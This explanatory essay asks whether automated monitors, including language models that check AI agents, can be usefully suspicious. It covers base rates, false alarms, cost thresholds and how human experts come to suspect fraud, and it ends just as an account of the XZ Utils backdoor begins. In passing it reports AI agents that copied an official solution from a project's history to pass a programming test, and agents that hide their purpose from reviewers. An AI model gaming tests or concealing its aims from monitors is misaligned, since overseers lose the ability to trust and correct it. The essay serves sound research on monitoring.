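# Can AI monitors become usefully suspicious, or do they only match rules?

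## Rules, anomalies and suspicion

An automated monitor reads records of behaviour and picks out those that deserve a closer look. Banks use monitors to check payments, companies use them to check logins and network traffic, and AI developers use them to check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The simplest monitors match each record against rules written in advance. Experienced security staff sometimes investigate because something seems off, before they can name a rule that anyone has broken. Whether a monitor can do the same matters because a fraudster or intruder who knows the rules can try to stay within them. The number of false alarms this would produce also matters, because people have to check each one.

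### A payment that breaks no rule

In an invented example, a small landscaping firm has banked with the same bank for eleven years. One February morning, someone logs in from the owner's usual laptop with the right password and sends $7,400 to a turf supplier. The bank's rules flag payments above $10,000, payments to certain countries and logins from unfamiliar devices, so this payment raises no alert. But the firm buys its turf between April and September, its February payments are normally rent and insurance, and someone changed the phone number on the account the day before the payment.

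A rule, which security engineers also call a signature, is a condition written in advance that raises an alert whenever a record meets it. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007; a revision drafted in 2012 was never finished) gives the example of a rule for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe", which will miss the same file renamed "freepics2.exe". The guide rates signatures as very effective against known threats and largely ineffective against unknown ones. It adds that simple signatures examine one record at a time, so they miss an attack whose separate steps all look harmless. Coverage grows as people add rules for known cases. After losing money to a case like the turf payment, for example, the bank could write a rule for large payments that follow a change of phone number.

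An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what is usual for a person, device, program or group. An anomaly detector first builds a profile from a training period, typically days or weeks of ordinary activity, and then measures how far new records differ from it. Whether the turf payment stands out depends on what the profile contains. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), distinguishes a point anomaly, which is odd against all the data, from a contextual anomaly, which is odd only in its setting. Its example is a shopper who spends $1,000 in Christmas week every year and then spends the same amount in a week in July. The firm's $7,400 payment is also a contextual anomaly, because the sum is ordinary for April but strange for February. A detector that compares only amounts will pass it. One that also takes the month into account may flag it, but somebody had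 to decide that the month was relevant, and that decision is a form of advance knowledge.

Unusual activity is also an unreliable sign of wrongdoing. NIST gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it will probably set off a false alert when it later runs.

Suppose a fraud analyst at the bank sees the payment, the season and the new phone number together. She can think of two explanations. The supplier may offer a discount for orders placed before spring, or a thief may control the laptop and have changed the number so that any call from the bank would reach the thief. She rings the old number to find out which is true.

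At that moment the analyst is suspicious: she judges that wrongdoing may explain what she saw, strongly enough to look closer. Suspicion comes in degrees, and she can revise it. Psychologists define it in much the same way. In *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) reviewed work from several disciplines and concluded that suspicion has three components that must occur together: uncertainty, extra mental work such as generating alternative explanations, and a perception of possible ill intent.

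Suspicion differs from accusation in being uncertain. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Air Force, illustrates the difference with a questionnaire about a teenage son who comes home before his curfew for the first time and goes straight to his room without a word. A trusting parent assumes that he is tired. A suspicious parent wonders what he might be hiding, or goes to his room to find out what is wrong. A parent who is certain that he is hiding something, and takes away his driving privileges without discussion, scores as paranoid. A monitor can also fail in either direction, by explaining away every anomaly or by treating each one as proof.

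### Noticing, suspecting, investigating

The analyst did three things that are easy to confuse: she noticed a discrepancy, considered wrongdoing as one possible explanation, and investigated. *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (Wash, 2020) found much the same sequence in interviews with IT experts. It also appears in an American court case, *Terry v. State of Ohio* (1968). Officer McFadden watched two men repeatedly walk past a shop window, peer in and confer. Walking past a shop is legal, but McFadden testified that he came to suspect them of "casing a job, a stick-up", and that he then thought it his duty to investigate further.

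The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a logical form to the step from noticing to suspecting, which he called abduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Testing comes afterwards. For example, a payment for turf in February is surprising but would be expected if a thief had taken over the account, so it is a reason to suspect that one has.

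In 1958, Harry Frankfurt raised two objections to this scheme that also apply to monitors. First, the scheme cannot produce a new idea, because the hypothesis already appears in its premises. An analyst who has never heard of thieves changing a phone number to intercept the bank's call may notice the change without suspecting theft. Second, infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact, so fitting the facts cannot be enough to make a hypothesis worth pursuing. Some crime could explain almost any odd payment, so a monitor that flagged every odd payment a crime could explain would flag nearly all of them. Modern accounts of abduction therefore involve comparing explanations to find the best one. The early-order discount explains the payment but leaves the new phone number as a coincidence, whereas the theft explains both.

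Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a case in which a language model noticed an action without suspecting it. Some AI agents taking a programming test had found the official solution in the project's version history and copied it. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge one such action. It rated the action as not suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step", which it is in ordinary programming. The model recognised the problem once the researchers gave it a report of the exploit. It had the record from the start but lacked the idea that a project's history might contain the answers. This is one action and one model, since superseded, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that such judges will stay unreliable. Still, the case closely matches Frankfurt's first point.

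The available tools also divide the three steps differently between people and software. With a rule, a person did the suspecting months or years earlier and wrote down the result. An anomaly detector handles only the noticing. Zhong and colleagues write that their own tool shows people distinctive patterns of behaviour and leaves them to decide whether anything is wrong, since many such patterns are legitimate.

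US law requires banks to take all three steps. Under the federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if, among other grounds, it is not the sort the customer would normally make and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. The turf payment is large enough to qualify, and it departs from the firm's habits. Whether the bank has to report it depends on what the bank learns from the phone call.

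### Detectors, language models and people

Anomaly detectors need no examples of wrongdoing, so they can detect attacks that nobody has seen before. But they tend to produce many false alarms where normal behaviour is varied or changes quickly. NIST adds that analysts often cannot work out why an alert appeared, and so struggle to confirm or dismiss it.

Language-model monitors read records as text and can weigh explanations in words. The common form is a prompted judge, a general model given written instructions to rate behaviour. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built one for security alerts. The model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and background on the people and devices involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence and a list of the events it relied on. To check another AI's behaviour, developers may use a trusted monitor,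 a model that they think is unlikely to scheme (covertly pursue its own aims). The monitor is often weaker than the untrusted model whose work it checks.

Human analysts work in bank fraud departments and in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that review an organisation's security alerts. Much of their work is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. They can do things that a monitor often cannot, such as ring a customer or ask a colleague whether a job was planned. They are not a perfect standard, so how often their suspicions are right should also be measured.

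### Counting the errors

Suppose that the bank's monitor reads 10,000 payments in a week, of which 20 are fraudulent, with the following (invented) results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Innocent | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real wrongdoing that the monitor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Machine-learning papers usually call this recall. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, here 100 of 9,980, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real wrongdoing, here 15 of 115, or about 13%. Roughly seven in eight alerts are false, despite the low false-positive rate, because the base rate (the share of all payments that are fraudulent) is only 0.2%.

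Whether 13% is good enough depends partly on how many alerts the analysts have time to check. If each check takes ten minutes, the bank spends about 19 hours a week to stop 15 frauds, which saves $111,000 if each fraud is the size of the turf payment. Most banks would accept that, even though a hundred innocent customers have to wait for their payments. But if the analysts have time for only 60 checks, the bank has to raise the monitor's threshold and will probably miss some of the 15 frauds. The number of alerts (or of false alerts) that reviewers can handle in a given time is called their alert budget. NIST describes the same trade-off, saying that in most cases reducing one kind of error increases the other.

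A monitor is usefully suspicious if it catches cases that no written rule covers and is right often enough to justify checking what it flags. The second condition is needed because a monitor could catch every fraud by flagging every payment.

### What would count as a yes

Whether a monitor is usefully suspicious depends on its behaviour. Bobko and colleagues define suspicion as a state of mind, but testing a monitor doesn't require settling whether a machine has one. The test is which cases the monitor flags, and whether its score rises when the new phone number comes to light and falls when the turf supplier confirms a winter discount. Writing "this looks suspicious" doesn't count as useful suspicion unless the model's alerts separate guilty cases from innocent ones.

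Convincing evidence that AI monitors can become usefully suspicious would have to show them performing well on held-out types of wrongdoing, at a fixed alert budget, compared with rules tuned with equal care. Held-out types are those the builders set aside while they wrote, tuned or trained the detector. Canale's experiments meet all these conditions in a simulated company network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, and they show why each condition matters.

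Detection rates mean little without a false-positive budget. Canale's simple signatures found 73% of the simulated attacks, but with 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to ten a day, the signatures found no attacks. The threshold should also be fixed before the test, because a tester who knows the answers can pick one that makes the results look good. With thresholds set in advance, the monitors that Canale favoured averaged around ten false positives a day, but went over ten in two to four of the seven test runs.

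Comparing a new monitor with untuned rules overstates the monitor's advantage, because real security teams tune their rules. They add exceptions, for instance for a server that sets off a rule every night while making harmless backups. Within the same budget, a monitor that added up weak signals beat Canale's untuned rules by 49 percentage points. After Canale tuned the rules and let the monitor use the tuned versions too, the lead shrank to between 11 and 19 points.

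For the held-out test, Canale wrote ten new attack types after finishing the rules. The tuned rules caught 85% of attacks of the types they were tuned for and 22% of the new ones. The drop is a fair measure of how far rules fall short when wrongdoing takes an unfamiliar form. A new kind of attack can still trip an old rule by accident, so only what a monitor catches beyond that 22% is evidence that it can do more than match rules.

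Held-out attack types are an imperfect substitute for new ones. In Canale's case, one person designed the simulation, the detectors and the "new" attacks, so the attacks may be less surprising than a real adversary's. A general language model has also probably been trained on descriptions of most known frauds and intrusions, including the trick with the phone number, so its training can cover an attack type that its instructions omit. Detecting such an attack shows that the monitor can go beyond the bank's written rules, which is valuable, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect wrongdoing nobody has yet described.

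## Why rare wrongdoing makes false alarms decisive

In the bank example, only one payment in 500 was fraudulent, so a false-positive rate of about 1% made seven alerts in eight false. Break-ins usually make up a much smaller share of the activity in computer logs. The rarer the wrongdoing, the fewer innocent cases a monitor can flag before false alerts far outnumber real ones.

### From error rates to precision

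Precision follows from three numbers: the base rate (b), the detection rate (d) and the false-positive rate (f). Suppose a monitor reads N cases. Wrongdoing accounts for bN of them, and the monitor flags dbN of those. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and the monitor flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts, N cancels out:

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. It converts the probability of an alert given wrongdoing, which a tester can measure, into the probability of wrongdoing given an alert, which a reviewer wants to know.

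Suppose a company's computers record 100,000 sessions a day, each covering everything from a login to the next logout. Intruders are behind ten of these sessions, and the monitor catches nine.

| False-positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.04% | 9 | about 40 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

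A team that can read 50 alerts a day has room for 41 false ones in addition to the nine real ones. Since there are 99,990 innocent sessions, the team can handle a false-positive rate of at most about 0.04%, or one innocent session in 2,400. A monitor that is right about 99% of innocent sessions would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day, which would take this team 20 days to read. Better detection hardly helps, because catching all ten intruder sessions would raise the precision of the monitor in the top row only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

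The same arithmetic applies to language models that watch other AI systems. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), models read the early steps of a task and predict whether it will end in something unethical. The paper assumes that 8% of cases are bad, a figure taken from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. At that base rate, if a monitor is right about 90% of the bad cases and 90% of the good ones, only 44% of the cases it flags are bad. This share is its precision, and it would fall to 0.09% if one case in 10,000 were bad. No model tested caught at least 75% of the bad cases with a precision of at least 70%. GPT-5.4, since superseded, had a precision of 100% but caught only 69% of the bad cases.

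A tester needs about 7,500 innocent cases with no false alerts to be 95% confident that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.04%. *PreAct-Bench* has 1,000 cases in total, including the bad ones, so even a perfect score on its innocent cases would not be enough to show this.

### Axelsson's argument and later refinements

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to detecting break-ins from computer logs. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

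Suppose a detector at this site flags only one innocent event in 100,000. If it caught every intrusion, a third of its alarms would still be false. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 42% would be false. If it flagged one innocent event in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day and about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

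Part of Axelsson's argument depends on how people respond to false alarms. He assumed a site with one security officer, who also has other duties. He expected that officer to stop believing alarms that were wrong about half the time, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He had no experiments on security staff and relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships.

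Axelsson then compared published test results with his requirement. The anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best signature-based detector came close to meeting the requirement, but the detection rates of such systems fell sharply on attacks new to them. But he called his base rates subjective, and wrote that proving detectors cannot meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they can.

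He also admitted that he had skirted the question of what counts as one case, which makes a large difference. Suppose that the ten intruder sessions in the company example all come from one stolen account among 2,000, and that the monitor gives one verdict per account per day. The base rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a 1% false-positive rate now means 20 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. But something odd could happen in any of an account's 50 daily sessions, so a 1% false-positive rate is harder to achieve per account than per session.

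In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument. He found that false-alarm rates had fallen at most tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by more than that. He calculated that on a large network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the network would need some 37,000 analysts on every shift.

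That figure depends heavily on treating every flagged packet as a separate alert for a person to read. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is milder when detectors judge whole sessions, and that software could merge duplicate alerts. But he points out that researchers who say analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance have never tested the claim.

He also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several quantities. Some mean the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, and others mean the share of alerts that are false. In the top row of the table, the first is 1% and the second is 99%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, can also mislead. A monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate at the company with ten intruder sessions a day.

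### The trade-off curve

Most monitors give each case a score and raise an alert when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between those two points.

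Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The area gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, including those too high to be practical. The team limited to 50 alerts a day could use only the leftmost 0.04% of the graph.

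When false alerts must be kept low, the monitor with the higher AUC can catch far fewer intruders, as two invented monitors show. Monitor A catches 60% of intruder sessions at a false-positive rate of 0.04%. Monitor B's curve climbs in a straight line to 90% detection at a false-positive rate of 5%. From those points, both curves run straight to the top right corner. With the threshold set for 40 false alerts a day, monitor A finds six of the ten intruder sessions every day, while monitor B finds about one every two weeks. Most readers of a results table would pick monitor B, because its AUC is 0.93 and monitor A's is 0.80.

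In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues give an example with one attack for every 100 innocent cases. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of innocent cases has a nearly perfect ROC curve, yet it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable. They recommend reporting precision alongside the detection rate, and computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate that the people reviewing alarms could handle.

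One weakness of precision is that it depends on the mix of cases in the test. The monitor in the top row of the table has 0.9% precision at the company, but would have 99% in a test where half the sessions were bad. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, therefore plot detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. They argue that people can't easily tell from a ROC curve whether a false-positive rate of 0.1% is much better than 0.5%. At the company, that is the difference between 100 and 500 false alerts a day. They also warn against maximising precision alone, since a monitor can approach perfect precision by flagging almost nothing.

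### When a closer look is worth its cost

None of this says how precise alerts have to be. That depends on what a check costs and what it can save. Let P be the probability that a particular case is wrongdoing, c the cost of checking it, and L the loss that the check would avert if it is. Checking brings an expected saving of P × L, so it is worthwhile when P × L is greater than c, or in other words when

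P > c / L

L is often smaller than the whole loss, because some of the money may already be gone or the check may fail. For the turf payment of $7,400, suppose a phone call costs the bank $12 in staff time and, if the payment is fraudulent, averts $6,000 on average, since a few thieves will fool the caller. The threshold is then 12/6,000, or 0.2%, so the bank should call the customer even if it expects 499 of 500 such calls to find nothing wrong.

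Now suppose the bank's software freezes the account automatically. This takes no staff time, but if the owner is innocent, the firm misses its payroll and may take its business elsewhere, a harm we can put at $4,000. Freezing averts a $6,000 loss with probability P and does $4,000 of damage with probability 1 − P, so it pays only when P is above 4,000/(4,000 + 6,000), or 40%. A suspicion of 5% therefore justifies the call, which gains the bank $288 on average, but not the freeze, which loses $3,500.

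The harm from acting on a false alarm can differ a good deal even between similar systems. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that flags errors in a language model's reasoning and makes the model think again. A false alarm can derail sound reasoning. In one setting, the monitor would help overall even if fewer than 30% of its flags were right. False alarms badly disrupted Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, so between 56% and 59% of the flags had to be right for the monitor to help.

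Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, answer Axelsson by objecting to any required false-alarm rate. They would instead choose the detector and threshold with the lowest expected cost. Their example uses a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which 43 of 660,000 sessions in a day were intrusions. They assume that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. For a detector resembling one of the entrants, the setting with the lowest expected cost catches 72% of intrusions at a false-positive rate of 0.015%. That means about 31 real alarms and 99 false ones a day, a precision of 24%. Axelsson would have expected the security officer to give up on such a detector. But missing all 43 intrusions would cost as much as 21,500 false alarms, and using the detector cuts that daily cost to the equivalent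 of about 6,100.

However favourable the ratio of costs, alarms prevent losses only if someone responds to them, so Axelsson's worry that officers will lose trust in alarms and stop reading them still counts. Staff time is also a limit. If each intruder session at the company threatened the same $6,000 and each check cost $12, checking the 1,009 alerts in the top row of the table would cost about $12,000 and save $54,000. But the company would need twenty times its present staff to check them all, and until it hires those people, the team should start with the cases where P × L is highest.

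*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) shows the same tension in a detector built to catch intruders who run malicious commands through a computer's own administrative tools. The detector produced far more false positives than the researchers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They still preferred having analysts sift the extra alerts to risking a missed attack. Whether that is the right choice depends on c, L and the number of analysts.

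Cárdenas and colleagues show that as attacks become rarer, or false alarms more costly, the threshold that minimises cost rises until the best policy is to raise no alarms, which amounts to switching the detector off. They add that attackers can influence the inputs to this calculation by attacking more or less often than the defender assumed, imitating normal behaviour, or sending harmless traffic designed to set off alarms. They would therefore compare detectors by their cost under the worst conditions an attacker could plausibly create.

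Following up on weak suspicion becomes much more practical if software checks the alerts before people do. Suppose a second program examines the 1,009 alerts from the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate, and passes on 90% of the real ones and 4% of the false ones. The team would receive about 48 alerts a day, eight real and 40 false, which is few enough for it to review. This assumes the second program's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If both make mistakes for the same reasons, many more than 40 false alerts will get through.

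### Whether feedback can teach suspicion

An experienced analyst can also take a quick second look and dismiss or pursue an alert on a hunch. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein ask when to trust such hunches. Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Klein for studying experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition served them well, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

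One of their examples is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers drew out the cues by going through particular cases with them, and some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The nurses met both conditions, because infections show early signs and a sick baby soon gets visibly worse.

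Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so feeling sure does not make up for the absence of these conditions. Misleading feedback can even reinforce wrong judgments. They cite an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he infected the patients.

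Fraud review meets the conditions fairly well. Thieves reuse tricks that work, and a phone call can establish within minutes whether the turf payment was fraudulent. If the analyst lets a theft through, the customer will probably notice the missing money and complain, although that may take weeks and the complaint may never reach the analyst. But skill in one part of a job may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein report a colleague's view that auditors who are expert with hard figures may be much worse at dealing with signs of fraud.

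Security alerts are harder to learn from. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out, because no customer complains when an intruder goes undetected. Arp and colleagues note that reliable labels are typically unavailable for network attacks and malicious software, so researchers use imperfect substitutes. Analysts also gain experience slowly. At 0.9% precision, an analyst who reads 50 alerts a day sees a real intrusion about every other day, and learns from it only if the investigation reaches the right conclusion.

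People reviewing AI agents get better feedback on some kinds of misbehaviour than on others. A reviewer can confirm that an agent copied the official solution to a programming test by checking what it opened. But if an agent successfully hides its purpose, nobody learns that the reviewer was wrong to pass it. The signs of misbehaviour may also change whenever a developer replaces the model. Even people looking at the same evidence often disagree. In *PreAct-Bench*, pairs of human raters judging whether a task was heading for wrongdoing reached an average agreement of 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

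Unlike the analyst, a machine that learns from the same feedback can pool the experience of a whole department and give the same answer to the same case every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. Formulas had the advantage where cues were weak and uncertain, because they detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein include finding the few loans that will default among such tasks, partly because defaults are rare, and recommend leaving it to algorithms.

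But they also list what an algorithm needs, including a reliable measure of the right answer, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Security data often lack all three. If the training labels are analysts' verdicts, the machine learns to predict those verdicts, and every attack the analysts missed becomes a training example of innocent behaviour. If people then check only what the machine flags, they never find the attacks it misses. A general language model partly avoids this problem because its training data also include published accounts of cases that someone investigated thoroughly.

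Rarity also makes random checks of unflagged sessions a slow way to find what the monitor misses. At the company with 100,000 sessions a day, the monitor misses one intruder session a day. If the team used all 50 of its daily checks on random unflagged sessions, it would find a missed intruder about once every 2,000 days. To learn within a reasonable time how much the monitor misses, the company would have to stage its own attacks and count how many the monitor catches.

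## How people come to suspect something: interviews and case accounts

Practice with good feedback may make suspicion more accurate, but it doesn't explain how a suspicion starts. Most evidence on that comes from asking people to recount particular cases. Much of it concerns phishing, in which a scammer sends an email under a false identity to get the reader to send money, reveal a password or run a harmful program.

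### Discomfort before suspicion

Wash interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. He took them back through each incident to find out what they noticed and thought at each step.

The experts began by believing the email. As with any other email, they worked out what it asked them to do and how that related to the rest of their lives. While doing so, they noticed small things that seemed off. Wash gives examples in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), written for general readers: a professional email that contains typos, an email from a busy executive that contains none, and a bank email that includes account details, when the bank normally says only that a message is waiting on its secure site.

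None of this proves fraud, and people receive odd but genuine emails all the time. At this point the experts felt uncomfortable and wanted another explanation for the email, but they became suspicious only when some feature of it, usually a link they were supposed to click, reminded them of phishing. They saw that phishing would explain the oddities, and began looking for technical details that could show whether the email was phishing. Once they had proof, they deleted or reported the email.

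The link is weak evidence by itself, since many genuine emails contain one. It mattered because it reminded the experts of phishing, which could explain the discrepancies they had already noticed. We would expect this from Frankfurt's first objection to abduction, because nobody can suspect phishing without having the idea of it. But the interviews don't rule out other ways for discomfort to turn into suspicion, since all 21 experts knew about phishing and Wash asked them only about emails they had identified correctly.

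### What people without training notice and check

Wash also interviewed people with no background in computer security. Almost all of them noticed several problems in a fake email and felt uncomfortable about it. According to his account in Route Fifty, the hard part for most of them was remembering that phishing exists. Those who were good at spotting it told him about specific incidents they had heard of. In one such incident, at MacEwan University in 2017, an employee received an email, supposedly from a construction contractor, asking to change the account number for its payments. The university sent almost $12 million to criminals and found out only when the real contractor called to ask where the money was.

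Wash concludes that stories about scams help people connect an odd email with fraud. That is plausible, although people who collect such stories may also be warier to begin with.

Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 Americans without technical expertise, asking each about one suspicious email they remembered. When asked what had stood out, 76% chose the request for action and 52% chose the topic. Fewer chose links (44%) or mistakes and poor quality (41%), the signs that phishing training tends to emphasise. Fifteen percent said that the body of the email lacked something important.

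Almost all the emails (95%) were unexpected. One respondent knew at once that an email was fake because it claimed to come from a client, a company that paid the respondent's firm and was never paid by it. A filter that read only the email would not have had this information. Wash and colleagues write that it is almost impossible to measure technically whether someone expects an email, and that software would have to surveil people to get such information. An AI assistant with access to someone's mailbox and calendar now has much of this information, though not what a colleague said over lunch. The respondents' advantage over filters therefore came at least partly from having more information, and a monitor with the same information might match them.

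Most respondents (73%) took at least one step to check the email. The most common step, taken by 36%, was to look more closely at the sender's address. Only 12% examined a link, and almost half of those did so by clicking on it, which is risky. Another 18% asked someone else for an opinion, and one respondent walked over to the colleague who had supposedly sent the email and asked him.

For *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Nthala and Wash sent a fake phishing email to 31 university employees outside IT, two or three days before interviewing them. The email claimed to come from the university's IT department and linked to a fake login page, followed by a form. This method came closer to showing how suspicion fails, which a survey of remembered emails cannot do.

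One employee, referred to as Bob, read that the university would archive or delete old files. He thought this policy was odd, since old files can still be important, and asked his colleagues whether they had received the same notice. None had, so he concluded that it was phishing. Another employee, Dave, was already filling in the form when it asked for his date of birth and address. The university's earlier forms had never asked for these, so he stopped.

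Nthala and Wash define suspicion as holding two explanations at once, that an email is genuine and that it is not. The definition helps explain what happened to Alice, who sorted her inbox by sender and saw that an email that appeared to come from the IT department was not grouped with the department's others. She wondered whether it was legitimate. Then she remembered that her own department had once asked IT for a special address, and supposed this email came from another one. The link worried her, because a colleague had once infected several computers by clicking one. But the email named her department and ended with the IT department's contact details, which reassured her. She had also recently clashed with her boss over an email she hadn't acted on. She clicked the link and completed the form.

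Alice noticed a real discrepancy and suspected the right thing, but then found an innocent explanation. She was reassured partly by details that any scammer could have copied. A monitor that weighs explanations in words could make the same mistake if it gives too much credit to explanations from the person it is checking.

### The doctor's sense of alarm

Doctors describe becoming alarmed without any particular explanation in mind. Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, held four focus groups with 28 Dutch general practitioners. The doctors spoke of a "sense of alarm", a feeling that something is wrong with a patient even though they have no objective grounds for it. They are uneasy about how the case will develop and feel they must act to prevent harm. Some feel it physically, in the stomach or as a faster heartbeat. They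 also described a sense of reassurance, which they often recognised only in retrospect.

Many of the doctors explained both feelings by whether things "fit". They compare the patient in the room with what they expected, based on the disease and what they know of this patient. One doctor said that patients usually sing the same song, and that a change of song gets the doctor's attention. If a patient who always insists that something is seriously wrong doesn't say so, that may be the cue. A doctor who didn't know the patient's habits would not notice the change.

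This seems to conflict with Wash's finding that people need to know of a kind of fraud before they become suspicious. But patients visit a doctor because they may be ill, so serious illness is always a possible explanation, whereas people reading their email have no such reminder that something may be wrong. The doctor can also act without naming the disease, by referring the patient to hospital or asking to see them again. A monitor instructed to look for wrongdoing is like the doctor in having a reminder that something may be wrong, but it often lacks the long acquaintance that the doctor has with the patient.

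The doctors found much of this knowledge hard to put into words. They said experience gives them a feeling for what is normal and how common different illnesses are in their practice, and that they have often compared a patient against this before they start to reason. Inexperienced doctors in the groups had gut feelings too, but the participants said beginners tend to ignore details that don't fit a diagnosis. Doctors who train others try to pass on the skill by asking trainees to reflect on what they feel during a consultation.

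If nobody can state a cue, nobody can write it into a rule or into a language model's instructions. A model might still learn it from examples, but only if those examples include it. The doctors mentioned cues such as the way a patient sits or speaks, which seldom appear in a medical file.

Not everyone in the groups trusted these feelings. One doctor said that anger at a patient stops the gut feeling from working, and some saw gut feelings as a pitfall to avoid. Stolper and colleagues collected descriptions of the feeling but did not test its accuracy, so we can't tell from the focus groups who was right.

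### When suspicion follows a checklist

Staff who look for money laundering describe something much closer to matching rules. Researchers ran five one-question polls among anti-money-laundering experts on LinkedIn, then interviewed nine experts with an average of 13 years' experience. In one poll, 72% of 490 people said the most useful basis for believing that a transaction might be laundering was recognising established indicators, ahead of similarity to past crimes, heavy use of cash and bad press. In another, 54% of 344 people said their organisation's policy had the most influence on the quality of their risk decisions.

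The first poll had no answer option resembling a hunch, so it tells us little about how often hunches matter. In the interviews, one expert described an intuitive sense for worrying patterns, and another called the judgements subjective. The experts also used context. For example, money arriving in an account looks suspicious if it doesn't fit the customer's type of business, and staff may then ask the customer's relationship manager to find out why.

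But the interviews also suggest that fear partly determines what staff report. One expert would report a transaction with no direct link to laundering if doubts remained, because reporting felt safer in dealing with the regulator. Another said that questions about money from officially designated high-risk countries can become so intense that one starts to doubt whether any good business comes from there. In such cases, knowledge of context has turned into prejudice, which a model trained on these experts' reports would also learn.

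### The XZ Utils backdoor

Detailed accounts of real incidents can show how people become suspicious, step by step, more clearly than answers to general questions. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered a backdoor hidden in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on Linux computers. The backdoor appeared designed to let an attacker in through SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely.

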